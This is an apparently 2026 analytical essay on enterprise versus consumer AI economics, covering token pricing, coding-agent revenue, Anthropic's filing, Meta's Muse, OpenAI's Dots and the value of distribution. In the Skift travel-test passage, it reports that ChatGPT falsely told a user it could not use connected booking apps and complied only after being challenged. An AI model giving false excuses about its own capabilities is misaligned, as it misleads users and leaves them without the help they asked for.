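Even software can be hard to check, since code can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain. A bigger problem for the argument is that how easily work can be checked depends on the task, not on whether the customer is a business or a consumer. A marketing plan is about as hard to check as a holiday plan. So the second premise explains why coding is ahead, but it is no reason to expect the rest of enterprise AI to beat consumer AI.

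Some evidence suggests that agents are spreading beyond coding. OpenAI reports that between February and the summer, the number of people using its Codex agent each week at business customers grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, and fivefold in engineering. The company gives no starting numbers, so the growth in legal work could be from 20 people to 2,160. Coding and operating computer systems also make up nearly 75% of the messages that business customers send to agents, and coding alone makes up almost 60% of those from designers. So part of the spread comes from people in other jobs starting to write software, rather than from agents getting good at law or design.

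Individual companies report larger gains. According to Sacra, the accounting firm PwC says it cut an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. PwC sells Claude-based services to its clients, so it benefits if the result sounds impressive.

### Paying for work instead of people

Most consumer subscriptions charge a fixed monthly price, but firms increasingly pay for each token, the short piece of text a model reads or writes. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models. Suppose an agent fixing a bug reads 2 million tokens, because it rereads the same files many times, and writes 100,000. The job costs $8 for reading and $2 for writing, or $10 in total, before any discount for rereading text. A developer who hands over one such job each working day costs her firm about $2,200 a year in tokens. If she learns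 to run ten a day, the firm spends about $22,000 on tokens for the same developer.

Usage data from OpenAI fits this pattern. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of tokens ChatGPT produced for its Enterprise customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already signed up by June 2025, it rose fourfold. Growth stalled in late 2025, then sped up in early 2026 for both old and new customers. This suggests that the product improved, since usage at firms that adopted at different times would not otherwise have sped up at the same time.

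Ordinary chat produced nearly all of that output in March. By June, Codex produced 64% of the combined total, although the two studies may not cover exactly the same customers. Agents write far more text per request than chatbots, so the change in tokens exaggerates the change in what people get done. The change in tokens also shows how quickly a firm's bill can grow when it moves from asking questions to delegating work.

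The growth is uneven. In January, the 10% of firms that used OpenAI's products most heavily generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms did. By June the ratio was 8.3. OpenAI presents this as a gap that typical firms can close, which would mean a great deal of future revenue. Perhaps they can, but they have had the same models all along, and some may have less work that suits an agent. OpenAI also selects a new top 10% each month by token use, so the ratio measures how unevenly firms use the products, not whether the heavy users benefit.

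A firm that pays by the token pays for everything its agents do, useful or not, rather than in proportion to the labour it saves. In the example above, the developer with ten jobs a day uses $22,000 of tokens, but a 10% saving is worth only $20,000, so her firm loses money unless the extra jobs save more of her time. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites an AI consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and extreme, but *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, also reports that some organisations have pulled back from Claude Code because of the cost. The first premise probably holds over several years, once finance departments have learned which uses are worth the cost, but until then some of the revenue comes from firms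 that haven't checked whether theirs are.

### Who owns a failure

In July 2026, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that agents had not progressed as fast as he had hoped. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives offered an explanation in *Why Consumer AI Appears to be Lagging Enterprise*. When an AI tool fails inside a company, someone files a ticket, and it is the job of either the company's own software team or the AI supplier, which wants the contract renewed, to fix it. When the same tool fails for a consumer, he goes back to Google without reporting the problem.

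MBI Deep Dives accepts that many corporate AI projects fail too, but firms, unlike consumers, have a way of keeping the ones that work. Suppose an engineer needs two weeks, costing $8,000, to connect an agent reliably to a company's travel system, and this saves 200 employees half an hour a month each. At $60 an hour, the company saves $72,000 a year and recovers the $8,000 in under two months. A family that books two holidays a year would save too little to justify the same work.

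AI companies are also paying for people to work on these problems. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026), then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described the firm as "a deployment company" as well as a research company. She named McKinsey, Accenture and two other consultancies as partners that help customers install its agents. Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to a similar network of partners.

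MBI Deep Dives based its consumer example on a test by Skift, a travel-industry news site. Skift reporter Adriana Lee used a free ChatGPT account to ask for a hotel near Times Square under $400 a night with free cancellation, and for a guided food tour in Paris under $150. ChatGPT gave her general web results. She then connected apps from Booking.com, Expedia and the tour company Viator, which should have supplied live prices and booking buttons, and asked for each app by name.

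ChatGPT didn't use the three apps, although all of them were connected and working. It took hotel information from the companies' public websites instead. When she told it to use Viator's app, it replied that it could not open or interact with it, and for Booking.com it gave an elaborate technical excuse. ChatGPT checked only after she typed "You are wrong", and it then returned live listings. An ordinary traveller would have had no way to know that the excuse was false, and little reason to argue with a chatbot when they could easily go to Expedia's own website.

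The test is good evidence that ChatGPT was bad at this in July, but weaker evidence about consumer AI in general. Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) reports that Claude found and used the travel apps with little friction, which MBI Deep Dives doesn't mention. If Claude could do the same job, the failure came from how OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and OpenAI could fix it.

Expedia confirmed to Skift that the failure was a known problem with the platform, so at least one company with a strong interest in a fix already knew about it. Consumer technology firms have also become very good at learning from people who leave without complaining. Google, for example, improved its search results for years by watching which links people clicked and how quickly they came back. A bug that affects hundreds of millions of people is worth far more engineering time than one that affects a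 single bank.

MBI Deep Dives is more convincing when it argues that AI companies can learn more from corporate customers than from consumers. Google can see when someone returns to the results page, but OpenAI can see only that a conversation about hotels ended, not whether the person booked elsewhere, postponed the trip or was just curious. A corporate customer would tell OpenAI what happened. So businesses probably do get working agents sooner, and consumers may get them later from companies that fix each problem once for everyone. This is a much better reason to expect enterprise AI to lead for some years than to expect it to lead permanently.

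Agents released since September do seem better at finishing a purchase. So many of Muse's early users shopped with it that it probably fails less often than ChatGPT did for Lee. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of Skift's test on Muse or OpenAI's Dots, so it is unclear how often they book a hotel correctly.

Newer consumer agents also need access that other companies can refuse, and better software won't change that. United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026), and Amazon has blocked Muse. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps inside ChatGPT in July, but neither let people pay there. It also cites Accenture research which found that only 9% of people wanted AI to buy things for them. Agents at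 work face fewer of these barriers because the employer owns most of the systems they need and can grant them access.

### How much firms spend on coding

Claude Code passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, less than a year after its general release, according to Morningstar. That was roughly 18% of Anthropic's total run rate at the time, about $14 billion. If Claude Code grew only as fast as the company after that, its run rate reached about $14 billion by October. Dresser wrote that OpenAI's Codex reached 3 million weekly users in April, more than five times as many as at the start of the year.

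Revenue from Claude Code and Codex does not include sales from other companies' tools, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which many programmers use Claude or GPT models. Adding up every company's sales would overstate the total, though, because some revenue would be counted twice. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, but it pays model developers for much of the AI it sells.

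AI adoption across firms is broad but often shallow. In February 2026, the economist Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Those answers mostly predate the spread of agents, so they are better evidence about chatbots at work than about agents. Axios cites newer data from Ramp, a corporate card company that can see what its customers buy, showing that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April by number of business customers. Ramp's customers lean towards young American companies, so its data is better for spotting a trend than for judging how far it has spread.

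### Whether firms get their money back

OpenAI researchers found no statistically significant correlation between a firm's revenue per employee and how much those employees used AI, according to *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune's AI newsletter in August. Fortune later clarified that the revenue figures come from before the firms started using ChatGPT, so they can't show how ChatGPT affected revenue.

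Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the financial reports of American public companies, and compared each firm's revenue per employee in one year with its use of ChatGPT in the next. For example, if one bank took in $500,000 per employee in 2024 and another took in $300,000, they would compare how much each used ChatGPT in 2025. To find out whether ChatGPT increased revenue, they would have needed revenue data from after adoption and a group of similar firms that hadn't adopted it.

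The study leaves open whether firms that use more AI have higher revenue per employee. After adjusting for size, industry and other factors, the estimated link between revenue per employee and tokens per employee was 0.036, with a standard error of 0.094, so the true link could easily be positive, negative or zero. In the unadjusted data, the heaviest users did tend to have higher revenue per employee, but firms with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. This will make later research harder to interpret, because if heavy users turn out to be more profitable in 2027, the reason may be that profitable firms could afford more AI.

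Forlini asks why OpenAI, which can see how much each customer uses, didn't also look at customers' revenue after adoption. Timing may partly explain this, since the usage data ended in March and few firms would have published a full year of accounts since they began using agents. But OpenAI also had little reason to hurry, because the results might be embarrassing. OpenAI employed three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors.

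For now, the best evidence of returns is that firms keep spending more even though they are free to leave. Anthropic's existing customers spend nine times what they did a year ago, mostly without long contracts, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them are mistaken. Some may be, because chief executives who fear falling behind rivals will pay for AI before anyone can show that it works. Companies did much the same with websites in 1999, and the technology turned out to be worth having even though many of those projects were wasteful.

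### Switching, and a few large customers

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than it took in during the previous three months.

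PitchBook, a financial data company, answers this objection in its analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*. It says Claude Code has 54% of enterprise coding and argues that firms have built it into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software, at "a depth that a model swap does not dislodge". PitchBook thinks a benchmark lead lasts six to 12 months but the cost of switching remains.

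Switching coding agents can be slow for a company. A bank, for example, may need months of security review before it lets a new agent access its code. But switching is easy for an individual programmer, since Codex can open the same files that Claude Code was editing yesterday. Companies that build products on Claude can also switch. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic now offers lower prices to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which it would have little need to do if they were already locked in.

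Switching is a greater risk for a developer that depends on a few buyers. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, a Chinese account that cites Reuters. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both of which let programmers choose between several developers' models. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, and the five largest together supplied about 25%, or 21% in the third quarter alone. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers, but losing one could still cost it billions of dollars a year.

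None of this would necessarily shrink enterprise AI as a whole. When Spellbook moves its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, an AI company still gets the money. But easy switching lets buyers bargain, which affects how much profit anyone makes.

### Cheap models and falling prices

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put more direct pressure on prices. Matt Rogers, who runs the household appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of firms moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. American providers now run Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on US servers and promise not to keep customer data, which addresses a common objection to Chinese models.

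Firms might go on paying for the best model anyway because the developer's time is expensive, at about $110 an hour. If an open model cut her $6,000 annual AI bill by 80%, her employer would save $4,800 a year, the price of about 44 hours of her time. So if the cheaper model wastes even one extra hour of her week, the expensive one is the better buy. This holds only while the expensive model is better at her work. For simple jobs, such as renaming a variable throughout a program, many models are already good enough, and a sensible firm will send those jobs to the cheapest.

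The economist Brad DeLong expects the gap to close. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, he argues that selling access to models is likely to become a commodity business, in which buyers care mainly about price. He compares it to air travel, which is immensely useful but has earned airlines very little, because they compete on fares and every flight costs money to run. DeLong thinks AI companies are in a worse position than ordinary software firms, which can write a program once and sell each copy at almost no extra cost. An AI company pays for computing each time a customer uses its model, and must keep paying to train the next one.

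The research firm SemiAnalysis disagrees. By DeLong's account, it argues that open models are still noticeably worse for serious office work and that computing power will be scarce until at least the end of 2027, so companies with the best models can charge according to what the work is worth. This is a good reason to doubt that profits will vanish next year, but it does little to answer DeLong's longer-run argument, since shortages end when suppliers build enough.

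So far, rising use has easily outweighed falling prices. Price cuts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter, but its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so the cuts don't amount to a real price war.

Thompson's 27 October article on Anthropic's filing, *Anthropic S-1, The Cost of Compute, Who Is Paying?*, concluded that the core business is very profitable but "competition may eat all of the profits". The company's spending commitments make this a serious risk. Rijo reports that they total about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year from the end of September. If prices fell by a third and customers used the models no more than before, Anthropic's revenue run rate would drop from about $80 billion to about $53 billion, while its computing bills stayed the same. But customers would use the models more at lower prices, and Anthropic has roughly $147 billion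 in cash, investments and available credit, so it could survive a bad year or two.

Anthropic plans to keep its models ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Coding contributes to this plan as well as to revenue, because an agent that writes good software can also speed up research on its successor. But OpenAI is trying the same thing with Codex, so this may keep both companies ahead of the open models without protecting either from the other. Anthropic's biggest customers also spend enough on Claude to make it worth hiring someone to use each company's offers to bargain with the other.

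## The case that the two businesses depend on each other

The largest AI companies are pursuing both consumers and firms. Between 28 September and 21 October 2026, Meta opened an enterprise platform alongside Muse, OpenAI launched Dots for both work and private life, and Anthropic announced a personal agent. One explanation is that each business makes the other cheaper to run or easier to sell. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company should sell it to anyone who will pay more than they cost to serve. People who like an assistant at home may ask for it at work. Both businesses can also run on the same chips, so a company can move them to whichever use earns more.

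If this is right, a company that serves only one market will struggle against a rival that serves both, and judging either business by its own profit may be a mistake.

### One training bill, two businesses

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on training models. Consumers bring in $6 billion and cost $3 billion to serve, which leaves $3 billion for training. Enterprises bring in $18 billion and cost $9 billion to serve, which leaves $9 billion. The company makes $2 billion in profit, but the profit of each business depends on how the accountants divide the $10 billion between them.

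| Who pays for training | Consumer | Enterprise | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each business pays half | −$2bn | +$4bn | +$2bn |
| Each pays in proportion to its revenue | +$0.5bn | +$1.5bn | +$2bn |
| Enterprise pays for all of it | +$3bn | −$1bn | +$2bn |

The last row is realistic, since a company might well train a model for coding and then offer it to consumers as an extra. But a manager who saw only the first row might close the consumer business to get rid of a $2 billion loss. The company would still have to pay the whole training bill, without the $3 billion from consumers, so its $2 billion profit would become a $1 billion loss.

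A better test is how much the company would save by closing a business. Suppose $4 billion of the training bill went on things only consumers need, such as a natural speaking voice or small models cheap enough to give away. Closing the consumer business would then save $4 billion and lose $3 billion, so the company would be better off without it.

The case for serving both markets depends on how much of the training they share. On Meta's October call, Zuckerberg said the company would keep building larger models and distil them into smaller ones for personal agents, meaning it would train the small models to imitate the large ones. The large models can serve both markets, while the small ones are mostly for consumers. In an October episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), he recalled agreeing to spend "$100 billion, $200 billion" before anyone had seen the models. That is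 a lot for one product to earn back, though it isn't all a training cost, because data centres are still useful if a model turns out badly.

The two businesses can share a training bill without having the same owner, because a developer can sell model access to a company that has the consumers. Apple, for example, agreed in January 2026 to base a new version of Siri on Google's Gemini models. The consumer company pays more than it would if it owned the model, since the developer will want a profit, but it avoids the risk of spending $100 billion on a bad model.

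### Sharing the same chips

A company that serves both markets may also need fewer chips. Suppose office work keeps 100,000 chips busy in the afternoon and 30,000 in the evening, while personal use keeps 40,000 busy in the afternoon and 90,000 in the evening. Two separate companies would need 190,000 chips between them at their busiest hours. One company serving both would need 140,000, about a quarter fewer. But cloud providers already pool demand from thousands of customers, so a company with only one kind of user can get some of this saving by renting chips from them.

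In July, Zuckerberg said on an earnings call that Meta was getting many offers for its computing at "a significant premium" over what it had paid. He expected more business customers to pay Meta only when its products got results for them, as many advertisers do, and said this would eventually let Meta auction its computing to whoever valued it most. Meta was spending more on computing from cloud companies at the time, so it probably had little to spare.

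An auction for computing can undervalue a new product. Suppose a bank will pay Meta $6 for an hour of computing on a chip, while Muse's users would bring in $1 in fees for the same hour. Meta earns $5 more by serving the bank. But if Muse becomes slow and people give up on it before they form a habit, Meta also loses whatever they would have spent in later years, and the bids don't include that money. While computing is scarce, the two businesses compete for it, and the one that earns more today will tend to get it.

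### Meta's enterprise platform

Meta (2026) launched the Meta Enterprise Platform on 28 September and hired CJ Desai, a former president of the business-software company ServiceNow, to run it. Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent* lists the platform's initial offerings as Muse, direct access to Meta's models, a coding agent called Muse Code, and Business Agent, which answers a company's customers on WhatsApp and Meta's other messaging apps. A day later Meta added a version of Muse for small businesses.

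Zuckerberg sought this extra demand because of the shared training bill, which he called "a large fixed cost" on the October call. Bell (2026) gives much the same explanation, though less kindly, in *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*. Meta had negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's translation of the call, and revenue from firms would arrive sooner than fees from Muse.

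Meta has two better reasons to sell to businesses than the size of its training bill. The first is that it already buys a lot of AI for its own staff. In both the second and third quarters, it named payments to other companies for AI tokens as one of the main causes of its rising costs. If Muse Code becomes good enough for Meta's own programmers, Meta can cut those payments even if no other company buys the product.

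The second reason is that businesses with their own agents could make Muse more useful. More than a million businesses were already using Meta's business agents each week in July. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, has one that handles a whole booking on WhatsApp, from choosing the car to paying for it. If Muse comes to Brazil, a customer's agent could ask Movida's agent for a price instead of having to navigate its website. Movida would also have little reason to block Muse, as Amazon did, because it has chosen to sell through an agent. Zuckerberg hopes for a network in which billions of Muses work with each other and with businesses. The consumer and business sides would then depend on each other, because each new business would make Muse better for consumers and each new consumer would give businesses more reason to join, an effect that selling a coding agent to a bank doesn't have.

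### Thompson's objection

The day after the launch, Thompson called Meta's move into enterprise "a big mistake" for a company with a chance to own consumer agents. He had already said in January, in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, that Zuckerberg's obsession with being a platform, a base on which other companies build their products, had harmed Meta.

Meta's record with office software supports him. In 2016 it launched Workplace, a version of Facebook for companies, and hoped that staff would take to it because they already knew how to use Facebook. Workplace had 7 million paying users by 2021, when Facebook itself had almost 3 billion users, and in 2024 Meta announced that it would close Workplace. Microsoft included a rival, Teams, with the Office software that most large companies already bought. Meta now faces a similar problem with coding agents, since many firms have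 already built Claude Code or Codex into their work.

Competition for chips is another reason to take the objection seriously. Muse was still available only in the United States and Canada in October, and 东方财富网's summary links the slow expansion to its high computing costs. If Thompson is right about the size of the opportunity, Meta should be putting every chip it can into Muse while OpenAI and Google are still developing their own agents.

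On the other hand, selling to firms would protect Meta if Muse turned out to be a fad, because firms would still pay for its models. Whether that protection justifies the effort depends on what Meta sells. Model access needs few extra staff, and business agents help Muse directly. A full attempt to take coding customers from Anthropic would need salespeople, security reviews and engineers to install the product, and it would do much less for Muse, so Thompson's objection is convincing against that part of the plan.

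### Whether people bring AI from home to work

OpenAI has argued that its consumer audience helps it sell to firms. When it announced in November 2025 that it had a million business customers, it said companies needed shorter trials and had less trouble getting staff to use ChatGPT because more than 800 million people already used it every week.

Some evidence supports this. In June 2025, Bloomberg reported that the drug company Amgen had planned to give 20,000 employees Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but that a year later staff were using ChatGPT instead. Employees preferred ChatGPT even though Microsoft had the contract and the office software. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so the models can't explain much of that preference.

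A company can spend less on training if its employees already use the same AI assistant at home. Suppose it buys ChatGPT for 1,000 employees at $25 a month each, or $300,000 a year. If 600 of them already use it at home and each needs two hours less training, at $60 an hour, the company saves $72,000. That is a good reason to choose ChatGPT, but the saving comes only in the first year. OpenAI's rivals also get much of the benefit, because someone who has learned to use ChatGPT can use Claude almost immediately.

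Anthropic has built a large enterprise business without a consumer audience close to ChatGPT's, so a large consumer audience is clearly not necessary. By April 2026, more than 1,000 business customers were each spending on Claude at a rate of over $1 million a year, double the number two months earlier (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*). A large consumer audience could still help, since nobody knows how much OpenAI would sell to firms if ChatGPT had never become famous.

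OpenAI's growth suggests that consumer use of ChatGPT now has a fairly small effect on enterprise sales. Its enterprise revenue doubled during the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT had passed 1 billion weekly users by August and had 1.2 billion at the end of September, so new consumers can't account for most of the increase. People who had used ChatGPT at home for years may have made it easier for their employers to sign up, but Codex and other agents better explain why firms suddenly spent so much more.

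Anthropic also benefited from employees who brought a tool to work. Programmers could try Claude Code on a personal subscription and then ask their employer to pay for it. But they were judging it on programming, so the employer could learn a lot from their experience about whether it would be useful. An employee who likes ChatGPT's recipes has learned much less about whether it can check a contract. A few enthusiasts who have tried the product on the same kind of work seem to help most, and an AI company doesn't need a billion users to find them.

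### Dots, for work and for home

OpenAI's Dots are the clearest attempt to sell one agent for both personal and work use. OpenAI built them into ChatGPT and introduced them at its developer conference on 29 September. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called jobs such as booking a plane ticket "trivial" and said the company wanted to be "way more ambitious". Most of the presentation was about getting work done, although each Dot is a small, colourful character with a cute face.

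The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, found this confusing. He suspects that OpenAI couldn't decide whether to compete with Muse or with Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and chose both. He argues that people may not use a product that can do everything because they don't know where to start. He also thinks OpenAI is giving up the consumer market it dominates to chase Anthropic, and lists its video app Sora and its web browser Atlas among the products hurt by this shift. He accepts that the shift seems to be working commercially.

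His friend Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, had almost the opposite reaction and got much more out of Dots than Muse. Siegler guesses this is partly because Newton is trying to build a business. Thompson also found Dots confusing, but thought there was more vision behind them than the presentation suggested.

OpenAI could fix the marketing quite easily, but it may be harder to settle who controls an agent that knows about both a person's job and her private life. Suppose a hospital administrator connects her Dot to her work email and her personal calendar. The hospital won't want patients' details in an account it can't supervise, and she won't want the hospital to find out that she has a job interview. OpenAI could give her two separate agents, but then nothing her personal agent learned would help her at work. Newton runs his own company, so he has no employer to worry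 about. People like him are probably the best customers for a single agent, but most workers are employees.

### Anthropic's late arrival

When Muse and Dots came out in September, Anthropic had no direct rival to either, though it had many of the parts needed for one. Shao notes that Claude Tag, released in June, could follow conversations in the office chat app Slack and return to unfinished tasks. From September, Claude could also keep working after users closed their laptops.

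The most likely reason for the delay is that Anthropic could earn more by using its computing capacity for other things. In April the company acknowledged that rapid growth had made its service less reliable, and by the third quarter it was renting expensive short-term capacity to keep up with demand. A free agent for millions of people would have made the shortage worse. Anthropic also had no obvious way to pay for such an agent, because it had promised in February to keep adverts out of Claude and had no shopping business like the one Meta is building.

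Anthropic changed course on 21 October, when it announced an agent that works without waiting for a prompt (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). The agent was available at first through a waitlist for American subscribers to the Pro and Max plans. Ten days later, people still had to join the waitlist (Bonifacic, *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*, 2026). Anthropic now has a rival to Muse and Dots, but it has offered Duet to far fewer people.

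Duet is also aimed at a different user. The examples on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, follow someone who runs a chain of cafés. The agent summarises changes to a $410,000 contract, prepares a health permit for a new branch and improves an investor presentation. Anthropic seems to be moving into personal agents through people whose personal to-do lists are mostly work, which lets it use what it already knows about business customers.

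Shao suggests that Anthropic launched Duet partly as a defensive move, because subscribers who connected their email and calendar to Muse or Dots might gradually stop using Claude. If so, Anthropic needs a personal agent to protect its other products, even if the agent earns little by itself. For now, Anthropic has limited the cost by making Duet share each subscriber's usage allowance with ordinary Claude chats. Duet checks connected accounts only every few hours, and those checks use some of the allowance even when the subscriber hasn't asked for anything.

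## Whether an existing user base gives a lasting advantage

Meta and Google can offer an agent to billions of people who already use their apps, while Anthropic has to persuade people to try Duet. MBI Deep Dives' *OpenAI's Dilemma* concluded earlier in 2026 that "consumer AI is simply too hard for startups" and that companies with large existing audiences may be destined to dominate it. Yet the most popular AI assistant, ChatGPT, came from OpenAI, which had almost no consumer audience before releasing it in November 2022.

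A lasting advantage would matter mainly for profit, because a company that rivals can't easily dislodge can charge merchants and advertisers more.

### What an audience does for a new product

The simplest benefit is free advertising. Suppose a start-up pays $4 each time someone installs its agent, and one person in four still uses it a month later. The start-up then pays $16 for each user who stays, or $1.6 billion for 100 million of them. Meta could instead put a button for its agent in Instagram and lose only what an advertiser would have paid for the space. Hardly any start-up can spend $1.6 billion on installs, but OpenAI can, since it has recently been losing about that much every two weeks. So this advantage protects Meta much better against small companies than against OpenAI.

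A default setting on a phone is harder to copy. Apple decides which assistant answers when someone holds down the iPhone's side button, and how much of other apps an outside assistant can see. A newcomer can only ask Apple for better access or pay for it.

Competitors can copy only part of the personal data an established company holds. Google has many people's email, calendars, photos and past searches, and in January 2026 it began letting Gemini draw on them for users who agreed. A newcomer can ask users to connect the same email and calendar, but it can't easily get ten years of their searches, and it depends on Google to keep the connection open.

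Payment details give little protection, because any app can accept Apple Pay or Google Pay. Contacts are the hardest thing to copy, but so far they matter little to an assistant. Unlike a messaging app, a chatbot works just as well when none of a person's friends use it. Contacts could matter more if people's agents started arranging things with each other, such as a dinner for six, though agents from different companies could do this by email.

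A company with a large audience usually has money too. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, the product designer Polat (2026) argues that people could do everything Muse does six months earlier with other agents and "a bit of tinkering". He credits its rise to a simple design, good marketing and a generous free tier, which Meta can afford because of its advertising business. If he is right, Meta's existing users helped Muse largely by generating the advertising revenue that funds it.

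The early user numbers fit this view. Muse's first 10 million users equal only about 4% of Facebook's 272 million monthly users in the United States and Canada at the end of 2023, when Meta last published the figure.

### How much a default is worth

The best evidence on defaults comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In 2021 Google paid browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion to make it the default search engine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). That was almost four times all its other search-related costs combined. About half of American searches went through the defaults these contracts covered. Another 20% went through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, where Google is also the default.

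The trial judge, Amit Mehta, found that people rarely change their default search engine and that many don't know they can. Google responds in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) that people use its search engine "because they want to, not because they're forced to".

A field experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues suggests that most Google users choose it when asked, but that some would be equally happy with Microsoft's Bing and never find out. When the economists made American desktop users of Google choose a search engine, Bing gained only about 1 percentage point of market share. They paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted wanted to keep using it. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back.

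This suggests that defaults are strongest when products are similar and people have no reason to compare them. AI assistants still differ noticeably, and new ones regularly get a lot of attention, so people have reason to compare them. If assistants become as alike as search engines, fewer people will look for a better one, and the company whose assistant is the default will have a bigger advantage.

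### Apple, Google and the new Siri

Apple has excellent distribution, with more than two billion active devices (RTÉ, *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri*), but it has struggled to build a good AI model. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced a deal to base Siri on Gemini. The deal also covers Apple's other AI features (Google, 2026).

Apple and Google didn't disclose the price, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. That is at most 50 cents per device a year. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to evidence from the antitrust case. Google therefore paid roughly 20 times as much to reach Apple's users as Apple reportedly planned to pay for Google's model.

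Google shows adverts to people who search in Safari and gives Apple a share of the money, but supplying a model for Siri doesn't let it show adverts. Google doesn't get the users' data either, because Apple runs the models on its own devices and private cloud (AppleInsider, *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data*, 2026). If people start using Siri to shop, Apple will be in a much better position than Google to collect fees on those purchases.

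Apple can also add suppliers. In May, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported that Apple planned to let people choose among outside AI services for tasks such as writing and making images. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) notes that ChatGPT had been the only outside option until then. A related plan would let people send questions to other chatbots through Siri. Tom's Guide's *Beyond ChatGPT* says Apple would profit from this too, since it takes a cut of subscriptions started through the App Store.

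Apple can earn money from assistants without having the best one, but owning the phone hasn't been enough to make Siri popular for difficult tasks. Thompson still described Apple's AI as "subpar" in October, when the company announced a new home device that relies on it. ChatGPT had reached 300 million weekly users by December 2024, just before Apple first built it into Siri.

### Where distribution worked and where it did not

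If an existing audience were decisive, the companies with the biggest audiences would have the most popular assistants. The companies' own figures, below, cover different dates and periods, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Company | Existing reach | Use of its AI products |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none before ChatGPT | ChatGPT: 1.2 billion people a week (September 2026) |
| Google | More than 3 billion Android devices | Gemini app: 1 billion people a month (August 2026) |
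| Meta | 3.64 billion people a day | Meta AI: 1 billion people a month (May 2025); Muse: over 10 million people have set it up (October 2026) |
| Microsoft | More than 1 billion Windows devices | All Copilot apps: 150 million people a month (October 2025) |
| Apple | More than 2 billion devices | Siri: 1.5 billion requests a day (June 2024, before the Gemini deal) |

Microsoft is the clearest failure. It had early access to OpenAI's models, put its Copilot assistant into Windows and gave it a key on new keyboards. In the spring of 2025 the technology newsletter Newcomer reported that the consumer version had about 20 million weekly users and had almost stopped growing. ChatGPT had 400 million at the time. Copilot did only a little better at work, where Microsoft has the contracts and the office software. By January 2026 Microsoft had sold organisations 15 million paid Copilot seats, about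 3% of the more than 450 million paid Office seats they had. The most likely explanation, as at Amgen, is that people found Copilot worse than ChatGPT.

Meta AI, Meta's older chatbot, shows how an existing audience can inflate a product's user count. Meta put it in the search bars of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and by May 2025 a billion people were using it each month. But few people sought it out. That September, the web-analytics firm Similarweb estimated that its separate app had fewer than 800,000 daily users. Many of the billion had presumably typed a question into a search bar they already used.

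Threads, Meta's rival to X, is the best evidence that an existing user base gives an advantage. When it launched in July 2023, people could sign in with their Instagram account and follow the same people with one tap, and 100 million joined in five days. Similarweb estimated that daily use on Android then fell by 79% within a month. Meta kept improving Threads and showing its posts to people on Instagram, and by January 2026 Similarweb estimated that Threads had about 142 million daily users on phones, compared with 125 million for X.

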